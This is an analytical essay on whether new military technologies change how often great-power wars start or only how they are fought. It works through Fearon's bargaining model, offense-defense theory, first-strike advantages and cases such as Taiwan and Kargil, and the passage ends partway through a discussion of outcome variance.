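# Do new military technologies change the likelihood of great-power war, or only how it is fought?

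## What is the disagreement, and what would count as an answer?

A great-power war is a war with at least one of the strongest states of its time on each side. The two world wars qualify, as does the Korean War, in which American and Chinese armies fought each other. The Soviet war in Afghanistan does not, because only one great power took part. Military technology plainly affects how states fight such wars, but historians, strategists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether it also affects how often they happen. The *onset* of a war is its start, and its *conduct* is everything after that, including how the armies fight, how long the war lasts and how many people die.

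One side holds that weapons affect only how wars are fought. On this view, states fight because they want the same land, fear each other's power or will not accept a humiliation, and they use whatever weapons they have. Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American and British governments, held a blunt version of this view. In *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, Gray (2001) argued that technology changes the forms of war, but the motives remain the "fear, honor, and interest" that Thucydides listed in the fifth century BC.

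The opposing view is that some weapons also change whether a war starts, so that leaders would fight over a quarrel they would have settled if the weapons had been different. The best-known version is offense-defense theory, which holds that wars are more likely when technology makes attacking easier relative to defending. The newest version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that an unrestrained race could end in violent conflict, while James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive.

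### Three claims in one

People who say that a technology "makes war more dangerous" may mean any of three things.

People who say that a military technology changes the likelihood of war may mean that it creates disputes. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over the Soviet missiles themselves. The Berlin crises, by contrast, were about the status of a city, and that dispute would have existed with or without any particular weapon.

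People who say a new military technology makes war more likely may mean that it makes disputes harder to settle, whatever the disputes are about. A government has less time to negotiate if it fears a surprise attack, and less reason to trust a deal if it thinks its rival will soon be much stronger.

Or they may mean that it makes war more destructive once it begins. This is a claim about conduct, and the historical record shows how far it can diverge from the other two. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, notes that since 1495 great powers have fought each other less and less often, but their wars have grown bloodier on average.

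Much recent writing on emerging weapons is also about conduct, though it is easily mistaken for writing about onset. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable, write that technologies developed since the Cold War call "strategic stability" into question, which they define as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, also studied escalation within a conflict. Her three Cold War cases gave little support to the idea that technology drives escalation by itself. More often it was "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition". Findings like these bear on onset only indirectly, when leaders foresee escalation and decide differently about going to war because of it.

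### Why both sides can be right

Suppose, for illustration, that two great powers have one serious crisis a decade, and that each crisis has a 5% chance of becoming a war. The risk of war is then about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. If crises come twice as often, or if each is twice as likely to become a war, the risk doubles to 1% a year. Over fifty years, that raises the chance of at least one war from 22% to nearly 40%.

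Politics strongly affects the number of crises because it largely decides which states have something to fight about. Technology could affect either that number or the share of crises that become wars. Because the two multiply, the risk of war can't sensibly be divided into, say, 80% from politics and the rest from weapons. There would be no wars if there were no crises, however unstable the weapons, or if every crisis ended in a settlement, however bitter the politics. It may therefore be true both that politics causes war and that a weapon has doubled the odds of it.

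The same reasoning applies to Talmadge's phrase, if one applies it to the outbreak of war rather than to escalation. A condition that is sometimes necessary and rarely sufficient still changes the odds of war, because some wars would not have happened without it.

Few specialists hold that military technology changes only how war is fought. Gray grants that nuclear weapons "helped induce caution" among potential belligerents. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that politics takes precedence over technology and that states use new weapons for aims they already have. But he sees the greatest danger in new technology giving Russia or China a military edge over vulnerable American allies, which could lead to a regional war with a risk of nuclear escalation. His argument therefore implies that technology can affect whether war starts, by giving states an opportunity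 to pursue their existing aims. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large technology's effect on the likelihood of war is, whether it raises or lowers that likelihood, and which technologies have an effect.

### War as a failed bargain

Explaining how a weapon might change the odds that a crisis becomes a war requires an account of why any crisis does. The standard account, from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the puzzle of why governments fight instead of settling. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. This is true even when each government thinks the war is worth fighting, because the same settlement without a war would spare it those losses.

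Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1.

- War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5.
- War is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, which means any deal that gives A less than 0.7.

Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a change in A's strength moves the range without changing its width.

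Costs in this model are relative to the value of the prize, so they depend partly on politics. If both states cared twice as much about the territory, the same casualties and expense would amount to 0.05 of its value instead of 0.1, and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65. A state that cares more will bear more cost and risk to get its way, a willingness strategists call *resolve*. Technology affects the probability of winning and the casualties and expense themselves. Fearon's later paper on the offense-defense balance assumes that a narrower range makes war likelier because negotiations then fail more easily, though Fearon admits this is "something of a conjecture".

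The result rests on three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, the states must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Given a choice between half the territory for certain and a coin-toss for all of it, they would take the half or be indifferent. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the prize must be divisible. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it.

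The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. It leaves out leaders who misjudge through bias or wishful thinking, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks the second group is very important in practice and sets it aside only to see how much can be explained without it.

Within those limits, the model implies that a weapon that makes attack more attractive may only get the attacker a better deal. To show that the weapon makes war more likely, one also has to explain what kept the two sides from reaching a deal. Fearon finds two such explanations convincing.

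Each side has **private information** about its own forces and resolve, and each has a reason to mislead the other. If, in the earlier example, A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6 but B puts its own chance at 0.7, A insists on at least 0.5 of the territory and B on at least 0.6. Those demands add up to more than the whole territory, so no split satisfies both.

Talking may not resolve these disagreements, because either side could be bluffing. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Berlin that they would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at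 once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how good its own army was. According to Fearon, Japan could not use that knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

New weapons plausibly make this worse, because nobody has seen them used in a war. Analysts in two countries may honestly reach different conclusions about what the same untested system will do. Fearon regards that kind of disagreement as a limit on reasoning rather than a fully rational cause of war, but it has the same effect on the bargain.

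In a **commitment problem**, the two sides agree about who would win and can see deals that both prefer to war. These deals fail because at least one side would have an incentive to break them later, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce them.

### Preventive and preemptive war

Arguments about technology often involve two kinds of war that arise from commitment problems of this sort. A state starts a *preventive war* to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a *preemptive war* because it believes the other side is about to attack.

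Preemptive and preventive war are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A government preempts when it thinks war is coming within days or hours and wants to strike first. It may fight a preventive war even when it expects years of peace, because it worries about the terms of that peace once its rival has grown stronger.

A shift in power does not by itself explain a preventive war. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it has strong reason to offer concessions now and promise restraint later. Fearon argues that the declining state has little reason to trust those promises, because it knows the rising state can demand a new deal once it is stronger. A weapon that does not exist yet can therefore contribute to a preventive war if the declining state expects it to cause the shift in power.

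A state starts a preemptive war because it doesn't trust its rival's promise not to strike first. That promise is hardest to believe when forces already in the field give a large advantage to whichever side strikes first.

### Why counting wars does not settle it

Great-power wars are too rare for us to answer the question by counting them before and after each major change in weapons. Using a standard list compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy, Fearon counts 20 between 1648 and 1789, four between 1815 and 1913, and ten from 1815 to 1995. The four wars between 1815 and 1913 are the Crimean War, the war of Italian unification in 1859, and Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Treating Japan as a great power in 1905 would add a fifth, so one choice of definition changes the count for that period by a quarter.

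The fall from 20 to four is probably too large to be luck, but its cause is unclear. Between those two periods Europe acquired mass armies, nationalism, railways and a new diplomatic order, and comparing two totals cannot separate their effects. Fearon finds the same difficulty in explaining the long peace among the great powers after 1945, because nuclear weapons are one of several possible explanations and there is "not enough data to sort reliably among them".

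Crises are more common than wars, but they provide only limited evidence about the risk of war. Kroenig cites a data set that records 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents during the Cold War, none of which became a great-power war. If each crisis had independently carried a 5% risk of such a war, the chance of avoiding one in all 17 would have been 42%. At a 10% risk, the chance would have been 17%, so a doubling of the risk would have been very hard to detect from the record.

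So the case for or against a particular weapon has to rest largely on other evidence. To argue persuasively that a technology made war more likely, a historian would need to identify how it obstructed a settlement and show, from what leaders said to each other when they made the decision, that this obstacle influenced them. The Japanese estimate of 1904 is evidence of this kind, because it ties the decision to attack to a belief about what Japan would lose by waiting. The historian would also need to account for cases in which a government faced the same obstacle and held back. Those cases are easy to overlook because a war that did not happen leaves far fewer records.

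## Do states go to war over politics and territory rather than weapons?

Specialists who play down military technology usually start by arguing that governments buy arms because they already have rivals, and fight over whatever made them rivals. Gray, in *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993), argued that policy shapes strategy and gives weapons their meaning, rather than the reverse. French nuclear missiles could destroy London, for example, but British governments do not prepare for war with France because the two countries have no quarrel worth fighting over.

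### Gray's argument

Gray argues in a 2001 paper that controlling arms means controlling the demand for them, which comes from fear, honor and interest. If he is right, limiting weapons does little to prevent war. He thinks the great powers made a mistake in the 1920s and 1930s when they tried to secure peace by restricting weapons without addressing their antagonisms. In his view, American strategists repeated it during the Cold War by believing that neither superpower would have a reason to start a war if both bought the right mix of forces, above all forces that could survive an attack. Gray includes himself among the analysts who grew up on this theory, and says it left out human beings and politics.

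He also doubts that a weapon can end war by making it too terrible. People hoped that TNT, machine guns, bombers and nuclear weapons would do this, but when weapons produce a stalemate, states look for a way around it. In the First World War, armies stuck in trenches learned to combine artillery and infantry so that they could advance again. When nuclear weapons ruled out all-out war between the superpowers, American strategists developed theories of limited war. These examples show that states adapt, but they are weak evidence about how often wars start. The armies of 1916 were already fighting, and theories of limited war did not lead the United States and the Soviet Union to fight each other directly.

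The political scientist Keir Lieber also defended this position in a book criticizing technological explanations of war. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *War and the Engineers*, judged his critique mostly successful.

### Are arms races a cause or a symptom?

Rivals often build up their forces before they fight, but political rivalry could cause both the buildup and the war, even if the buildup had no effect of its own. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that some wars follow arms races and some do not, and that some overlap is to be expected. States that think they may fight each other arm against each other, and few states go to war with a country they had never considered an enemy.

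In a much-debated test of serious disputes between major powers, 23 of the 28 that followed rapid buildups on both sides became wars, compared with only 3 of the 71 others. Critics pointed out that the test had counted many pairs of states within the two world wars as separate wars. Gray's objection would apply even without that problem, because the states that armed fastest may have been the ones with the worst quarrels. But buildups could still do harm, because a bad quarrel could lead to an arms race that then makes the quarrel harder to settle.

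Gray also questioned whether weapons programs respond to each other as closely as the phrase "arms race" suggests. Around 1970, American opponents of Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, warned that it would provoke a Soviet response. Gray answered that Soviet programs followed five-year plans and the Soviet military's own ideas about how to fight a nuclear war. He thought the overall size of the American defense effort influenced Moscow more than any single American weapon did. Gray advised on the American MX missile for many years and was partly answering its critics, so he was not a neutral observer. His argument also concerns why states build weapons, not how those weapons affect the chance of war once they exist.

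The British military historian Hew Strachan argued in a US Army War College podcast, *Hew Strachan* (Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026), that arms races very rarely lead to war and that states fight for "deep political reasons". Britain and France competed at sea for much of the later nineteenth century. France launched the ironclad *Gloire*, and Britain answered with the more advanced *Warrior*. The rivalry ended with the Entente of 1904, which settled colonial disputes, including who would control North Africa. According to Strachan, the naval race caused neither a war nor that settlement.

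He says much the same about the Anglo-German naval race, which many people still blame for the First World War. Early in 1914 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, thought relations with Germany were calmer than they had been for years. When the crisis came in July, he kept the reserve fleet together instead of sending it home, but Britain did not use the navy to threaten Germany. A threat would have had little effect anyway, because German leaders were thinking about a war on land.

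Strachan also denied that states usually attack when they gain a temporary lead in weapons. He offered only one possible exception, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. He cited Stalin as an example of restraint, because in 1939 Stalin had the largest and most advanced tank force in the world and did little with it beyond a badly fought war against Finland. That example omits the Red Army's invasion of eastern Poland in September 1939. But Stalin had just made a deal with Hitler to divide Poland, so politics explains the invasion better than the Soviet lead in tanks does.

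Jacob Stoil, a historian of the Middle East, challenged Strachan's account by suggesting that arms races in Europe might have caused wars elsewhere, and Strachan agreed entirely. European competition produced warships that could bombard Alexandria and machine guns that could destroy an African army. In Kitchener's campaign in Sudan, about 48 men died on the British side and thousands on the Sudanese side. Britain had political reasons for being in Egypt and Sudan, but winning with so few losses made conquest much easier to choose. None of these wars was between great powers, because the technology mattered most where only one side had it.

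Stoil also raised the 2026 war with Iran. He said that Israel and Iran had not been in a nuclear arms race, but that a new capability was about to change the strategic situation, and that this led to war. Strachan replied that there had been little public discussion of nuclear weapons being used. He did not explain why fear of a future weapon should count as a symptom rather than a cause. His examples are mostly of rivals that both armed over many years, so they are weaker evidence about a sudden change that only one side expects to benefit from.

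### Talmadge's Cold War cases

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist at Georgetown University, also puts politics first, though she writes about escalation within wars. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, she described technology as an "intervening variable", a step between a cause and its effect. On this account, a government first wants to be able to escalate and then looks for weapons that make this possible.

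One of her cases is MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, explains that the strategy relied on massive nuclear retaliation when the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalation. If better weapons had driven the threats, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

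The case is good evidence against the idea that new weapons automatically make leaders more aggressive. It is weaker evidence that technology had no independent effect. Leaders may have become more cautious because better weapons, including Soviet ones, had made nuclear war more destructive. If so, technology had a large effect, but it encouraged restraint.

Talmadge does see a larger role for technology in *inadvertent* escalation, which happens when a state takes a step that its rival misreads as something worse. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that whoever moves first will gain an advantage. But in a later talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge (2023) reported preliminary evidence that policymakers had usually created the link between new technology and escalation on purpose, and less often by accident or mistake.

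She acknowledged that the subject is hard to study, because researchers have to estimate how weapons that nobody has built yet would change the odds of nuclear war, which is itself extremely rare. She therefore looks at earlier periods when new weapons first appeared. That history can show what leaders did with those weapons, but it can't rule out that a very different technology would affect leaders differently. The pattern also may not hold for the decision to start a war, because a government that is already fighting has usually accepted losses that a government at peace can still avoid.

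### What have wars been about?

If states fight over politics and territory, those issues should recur in past wars. K. J. Holsti's *Peace and War* (1991) records the issues at stake in 177 wars between 1648 and 1989. Territory was a leading issue throughout, although its share fell after 1945, when more wars concerned the creation or survival of states.

In *Why Nations Fight*, Richard Ned Lebow (2010) studied the motives of the states that started 94 wars since 1648, all involving great powers or rising powers. He found 107 motives, since some wars had more than one.

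| Motive | Number | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank and respect among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Holsti measured the issues states fought over, while Lebow measured their motives, which is why they seem to disagree about whether wars are mostly about territory or standing. For example, a state may demand a province because losing it was humiliating, in which case the issue is territory and the motive is standing.

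Both lists fit the specialists' view, but they could hardly have contradicted it. States don't go to war *over* a first-strike advantage in the way they go to war over a province. If two governments quarrel about a border and one attacks because it fears being attacked first, Holsti would classify the war as one about territory, while Lebow would probably classify the fear under security. Security accounts for less than a fifth of the motives Lebow records, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's weapons is a common reason for war. But his categories describe what the attacker wanted, not why it couldn't get enough of it by negotiating.

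In *The Steps to War* (2008), Paul Senese and John Vasquez studied disputes from 1816 to 2001 in which at least one state threatened, displayed or used military force, whether or not war followed. Disputes over territory were more likely to become wars than disputes over policy or over who should govern a country. The risk was higher still when the rivals had outside allies, had clashed repeatedly or were in an arms race, although this pattern fits the years before 1945 better than the Cold War.

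This result supports the specialists on territory, and most of the other steps are political too. But one step is an arms race, which in this theory adds to the danger instead of merely reflecting it. Gray could still answer that states with the most dangerous quarrels are the most likely to arm.

### Taiwan

Kroenig complains that studies of new technology and nuclear strategy too often give little attention to the geopolitical setting. Taiwan is the most likely setting for a war between the United States and China. Beijing has claimed the island since the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and the United States has kept open the possibility of defending it.

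The conditions that Beijing has set for using force are mostly political. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorizes "non-peaceful means" in three situations:

- Taiwan secedes from China.
- Major incidents occur that would lead to its secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted.

The law does not mention the military balance. The US Defense Department's reports on China's military have listed more possible triggers than the law does, including unrest on the island, indefinite delays in unification talks, foreign military intervention and Taiwan acquiring nuclear weapons. Beijing would object to those weapons for political reasons, since they could make Taiwan's separation permanent, but in this case a weapon could itself bring on a war.

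Domestic legitimacy also matters in China's decisions about Taiwan, because Xi Jinping has made unification part of what he calls the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation. The Communist Party could be badly weakened at home if it appeared to lose Taiwan for good, and a failed invasion might weaken it even more. How these concerns affect a decision to invade depends partly on whether Chinese leaders expect the United States to fight and whether they think their own forces could win.

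Military readiness depends on technology, possibly including AI, but being ready to attack is different from deciding to. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said Xi Jinping had told China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or in any other year.

In the spring of 1950, China was preparing to invade Taiwan. In June, after North Korea attacked South Korea, President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and Beijing postponed the operation. China's leaders wanted the island as much as before, but an American political decision had changed their ability to take it. That decision mattered because the United States had a powerful navy and China had almost none.

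### Motive and opportunity

China has claimed Taiwan for more than 75 years. Serious crises in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 did not lead to war between China and the United States. The claim explains why a war might happen there rather than elsewhere, but it can't by itself explain why a war would start in one year rather than another, because it has been constant.

The same is true of many territorial disputes. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and many French people never accepted the loss. The two countries nevertheless stayed at peace for 43 years. When war came in 1914, it began with a crisis in the Balkans.

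Studies of what wars were about mostly measure motives, meaning what a state stands to gain from a war. Weapons are more likely to affect opportunities, meaning situations in which a state can attack with a reasonable hope of getting what it wants. Weapons may also affect whether two states can trust each other to keep a settlement.

Lists of motives can't settle this question, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 territorial disputes become wars, and 2 of 100 other disputes do. A historian who studies the 12 wars will find that 10 were about territory and correctly conclude that territorial disputes are dangerous.

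Now suppose that in half of the territorial disputes, one side would gain a lot by striking first, and that 8 of the 10 wars came from that half. The risk of war would be 16% in disputes with a first-strike advantage and 4% in the rest. If the weapons caused that difference, they quadrupled the risk, but the historian's list of what the wars were about would be the same.

### Can politics explain the timing as well?

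The specialists reasonably reply that political conditions change too. New leaders take power, alliances form and collapse, and governments become more or less willing to accept the losses of war. Any of these changes may make a dispute dangerous after decades of peace, even without new weapons.

Alliances provide the clearest example. Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later. No new weapon had appeared that week, but the pact greatly improved Hitler's opportunity by removing the danger that the Soviet Union would fight on Poland's side.

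Leaders also affect whether states go to war. Strachan describes a stable state that keeps its forces up to date without threatening anyone until a change of government gives control of them to someone who will use them. He mentions Hitler as an example. Many Germans had resented the Treaty of Versailles since 1919, but Germany did not start a war until it had a leader willing to risk one.

But Hitler did not start a war in 1933 either. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men without tanks or an air force, and he spent his first six years in power rearming. Much of that meant building more weapons rather than inventing new ones. Even so, the war of 1939 needed both the leader and the weapons. The same is true of Strachan's own example, in which the new government is dangerous partly because of the forces it inherits.

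Resolve is harder to use as an explanation. If the only evidence that a government had become more willing to fight is that it fought, then saying "its resolve increased" only restates that it went to war. The explanation needs evidence from before the decision, such as a change in what leaders told each other in private about the losses they would accept. Weapons can also affect resolve. A government may be willing to lose 5,000 soldiers over an island but not 50,000, and the number it expects to lose depends partly on the weapons both sides have.

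Another argument for the political view is that wars almost always start because leaders decide to start them. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, notes that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorization. This is a good reason to doubt that a malfunction or a clash between patrols would start a major war that nobody wanted. But technology could still affect leaders' decisions. A president who has only ten minutes to decide might authorize an attack that he would have rejected if he had ten days.

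AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders won't give AI control over nuclear weapons, and that using them will always be a decision of "politics and war". But it argues that AI could make leaders more likely to choose war by feeding an arms race, misleading them about what is happening or leaving them less time to think.

The best test of the political explanation would be a case in which a weapon changed while the leaders, alliances and quarrel stayed the same, but such cases are hard to find. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the following year Pakistani forces crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, which led to a small war. South Asian Voices argues that nuclear weapons did not prompt the operation, because Pakistan was using an old plan to pursue goals it had before it had the bomb.

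But the age of the plan supports the opposite argument just as well. If Pakistan had wanted to do this for years but acted only after the tests, perhaps the weapons made it feel safe enough to try. The specialists could reply that Pakistan's army also got a new chief in October 1998, Pervez Musharraf, who oversaw the operation. The tests and his appointment came within five months of each other, so the timing fits both explanations.

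## How could a weapon make war more or less likely?

Offense-defense theory holds that war is more likely when conquest is easier. The idea is old, but the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its modern form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If a country raises a larger army to guard its border, its neighbor has to consider that the army could also invade, and may raise a larger army of its own. Both countries can end up less secure even if neither wants anything the other has.

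Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance. In a passage that Fearon quotes, he says offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. The severity also depends on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, two peaceful governments can reassure each other by buying only defensive forces, such as coastal guns, which protect a harbor but cannot be used to invade. If offense has the advantage and the forces look alike, even a government that wants only to keep what it has may conclude that attacking is the best way to do so.

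### Ten dangers of easy conquest

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that easy conquest leads to war in ten ways, and that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects. He calls offense "dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, because conquest is almost never easier than defense.

When conquest is easy, even fairly moderate governments are tempted to expand, because they lose less by attacking and succeed more often. Borders are also harder to defend, so governments that feel insecure try to take strong points, buffer territory and sources of raw materials. They also resist other states' gains more fiercely, because a rival can use a small conquest to make a larger one.

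A weapon that makes conquest easier also makes governments hurry. Suppose one state has twice its rival's forces, and a surprise attack by the rival would reverse the ratio. If conquest requires three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer the other before or after the attack. If it requires only one and a half times as many, the attack would leave the rival able to conquer a state that could previously have conquered it. Slower changes in the balance of forces matter more for the same reason, which strengthens the case for preventive war.

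Diplomacy also becomes harder. Governments more often use the *fait accompli*, acting without warning and leaving the other side to accept the result or fight. They trust agreements less because cheating brings larger rewards, and they demand better verification while becoming more secretive themselves. This secrecy can lead a rival to underestimate them and start a war it expects to win.

Van Evera also expects faster arms races, which change the military situation so quickly that leaders misjudge who is ahead. Finally, he warns that easy conquest reinforces itself, because states respond by adopting offensive plans and forces that make conquest even easier.

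Fearon finds many of these arguments plausible but incomplete. Most of them explain why attacking becomes more attractive, but not why the two sides can't settle. Van Evera's points about secrecy and surprise attack come closer to explaining that, because secrecy gives each side private information and the fear of surprise creates a commitment problem. So does his point about small conquests leading to larger ones, since a state that gives up a fortress today has less power to refuse the next demand.

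Fearon also objects that the theory often treats leaders as if they could not see the danger and respond to it. If governments understand that conquest has become easy, they may form alliances sooner or agree to punish any state that adopts the new forces. Peace could then follow a technology that favors attack, partly because governments were alarmed enough to take these steps.

### Measuring the balance

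In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offense-defense balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $100 billion and an attacker would need to spend $300 billion to beat it, the ratio is 3. An invention that cut the attacker's cost to $150 billion would lower the ratio to 1.5 and shift the balance toward offense. Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use the available technology as well as they can, because otherwise the ratio might only reflect how badly one army was run.

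Fearon uses a different definition, in which a change favors offense if it increases the value to a state of attacking its rival minus the value of defending against an attack by that rival. A wider sea between two countries, for example, favors defense because it makes attacking worth less compared with defending.

He then shows that a shift in this balance may leave the likelihood of war unchanged, or even move it in the opposite direction, because a state can choose to attack but can't choose to be attacked. A peaceful settlement therefore has to be at least as good for each side as attacking. How well a state would do as the defender doesn't affect what it can insist on.

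### Four changes and their effects

The table below applies this reasoning to two states, A and B, that dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The numbers are made up. In the first row, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting causes each side losses worth 0.1. Every other row changes one thing from the first row.

| Change | Smallest share A would accept | Largest share B would let A have | Width of bargaining range |
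|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A becomes stronger and wins 70% of the time | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A war costs each side only 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whichever side attacks first wins 58% of the time | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| A war costs the attacker 0.12 and the defender 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

When A becomes stronger, the range moves but does not shrink. Fearon reports that in one simple model, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the probability of war does not depend on the balance of power, though he says this result "does not generalize very far". But A will now reject an even split, which was acceptable to both sides before, so they have to negotiate again. Those negotiations may fail if B doubts that A has become stronger.

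War becomes more likely when countries expect to lose less by fighting or can fund it more easily, even if attackers and defenders benefit equally. Fearon's examples include better medicine that saves wounded soldiers, financial systems that help governments borrow, and an effective defense against ballistic missiles. Each could make both sides more willing to fight without changing the offense-defense balance. This is a reason to be wary of claims that a technology is safe because it is defensive.

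Some changes lower costs mainly for the attacker. Before governments regularly supplied their armies, a ruler had to pay his troops from the treasury at home but could let them live off plunder abroad. Shortly before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV said it would be more convenient to put his army on Spanish lands than to keep feeding it at his subjects' expense.

The last row shows a change that favors offense but makes war less likely. Suppose new weapons destroy more of the cities and farmland around a battlefield. Being invaded becomes much worse than invading, so the offense-defense balance shifts toward offense. But invading also becomes slightly worse than it was, so each side will accept a slightly worse deal to avoid it, which widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Someone who looked only at the offense-defense balance would predict that war had become more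 likely.

### The advantage of striking first

In the fourth row, the two states are still equally strong and war costs them as much as it did at the start. The only change is that whoever attacks first wins 58% of the time instead of 50%. This removes four-fifths of the range, because each side can demand what it would get by striking first, even though only one of them could strike first.

If the first attacker won 60% of the time, each side would insist on at least half, so an even split would be the only settlement both would accept. Above 60%, no settlement would satisfy both. In general, the width of the range of settlements both sides would accept is their combined cost of war minus the first-strike advantage, which is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if its opponent does.

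This is the commitment problem behind preemptive war. Moving forces back from the border or making them harder to destroy could solve it, but better information can't.

The way states deploy a weapon therefore matters as much as the weapon itself. Fearon notes that nuclear weapons favor defense if states keep them in forces that can survive an attack, but give each side a strong reason to strike first if they are kept in bombers crowded onto exposed airfields. Some technologies may allow both outcomes, with each state copying the other's posture. Fearon sees a natural role for arms control in such cases, since an agreement could help both sides settle on the safer posture.

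### Powerful but easy to disable

Exposed bombers are an example of a more general problem. Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) argued in *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* that a new technology can make a military stronger while giving both sides a reason to attack first. Her main example is digital technology. The danger depends on how heavily a military relies on a new capability and how easily an adversary can exploit its weaknesses, and she expects "pockets of dangerous instability" where both are high.

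The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* defines a digitally dependent force as one that has kept no older ways of working to fall back on when its networks fail. A force that uses computers but has kept those methods can carry on, though less effectively. CNAS (2016) warned that digital dependence could expose the United States to a debilitating first strike, or push it to strike first while its digital capabilities still worked.

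Suppose that two states dispute a territory, and that a war would leave each side with losses equal to 10% of the territory's value. One state would win 70% of the time with its networks working, but only 30% of the time if its rival disabled them at the start. That state can demand 60% of the territory, because it could attack while its networks were intact. The rival can also demand 60%, because it would win 70% of the time by disabling the networks first, so no division satisfies both.

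Now suppose the state buys backup radios and trains its troops to work without the network, so that it would still win 55% of the time after losing it. The rival can then demand only 0.35, and any settlement that gives the state between 0.6 and 0.65 is acceptable to both. The backup makes a settlement possible because it reduces what the rival would gain by attacking, even though it doesn't make the state any better at attacking.

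This argument holds only if the rival believes that it could disable the networks quickly and that the state could not repair them in time to matter. If a first strike would probably fail, the state's dependence on its networks gives the rival little reason to attack. A dependent military is not necessarily in danger, because the rival still needs a quarrel serious enough to risk a war.

### Wars that end in total victory or defeat

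Fearon's remaining factor is the *variance* of outcomes, meaning how likely a war is to end in total victory or total defeat rather than stalemate or small gains. Offense-defense theorists had mostly overlooked it. Variance matters because most governments care more about surviving than expanding, so they value the last tenth of their own territory more than an extra tenth taken from a neighbor.

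His numerical example represents this by setting the value of a state's share *x* of its region's territory at √*x*. Holding none of the territory is worth 0, holding half is worth about 0.71, and holding all of it is worth 1, so the first half is worth much more than the second.

Suppose first that a war ends in either total victory or total defeat, with equal chances. Its expected value is

½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5.

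A guaranteed share of 0.25 has the same value, because √0.25 = 0.5. The state would therefore accept any settlement that gave it more than a quarter of the territory. If its rival has the same preferences, the rival would too, so the bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

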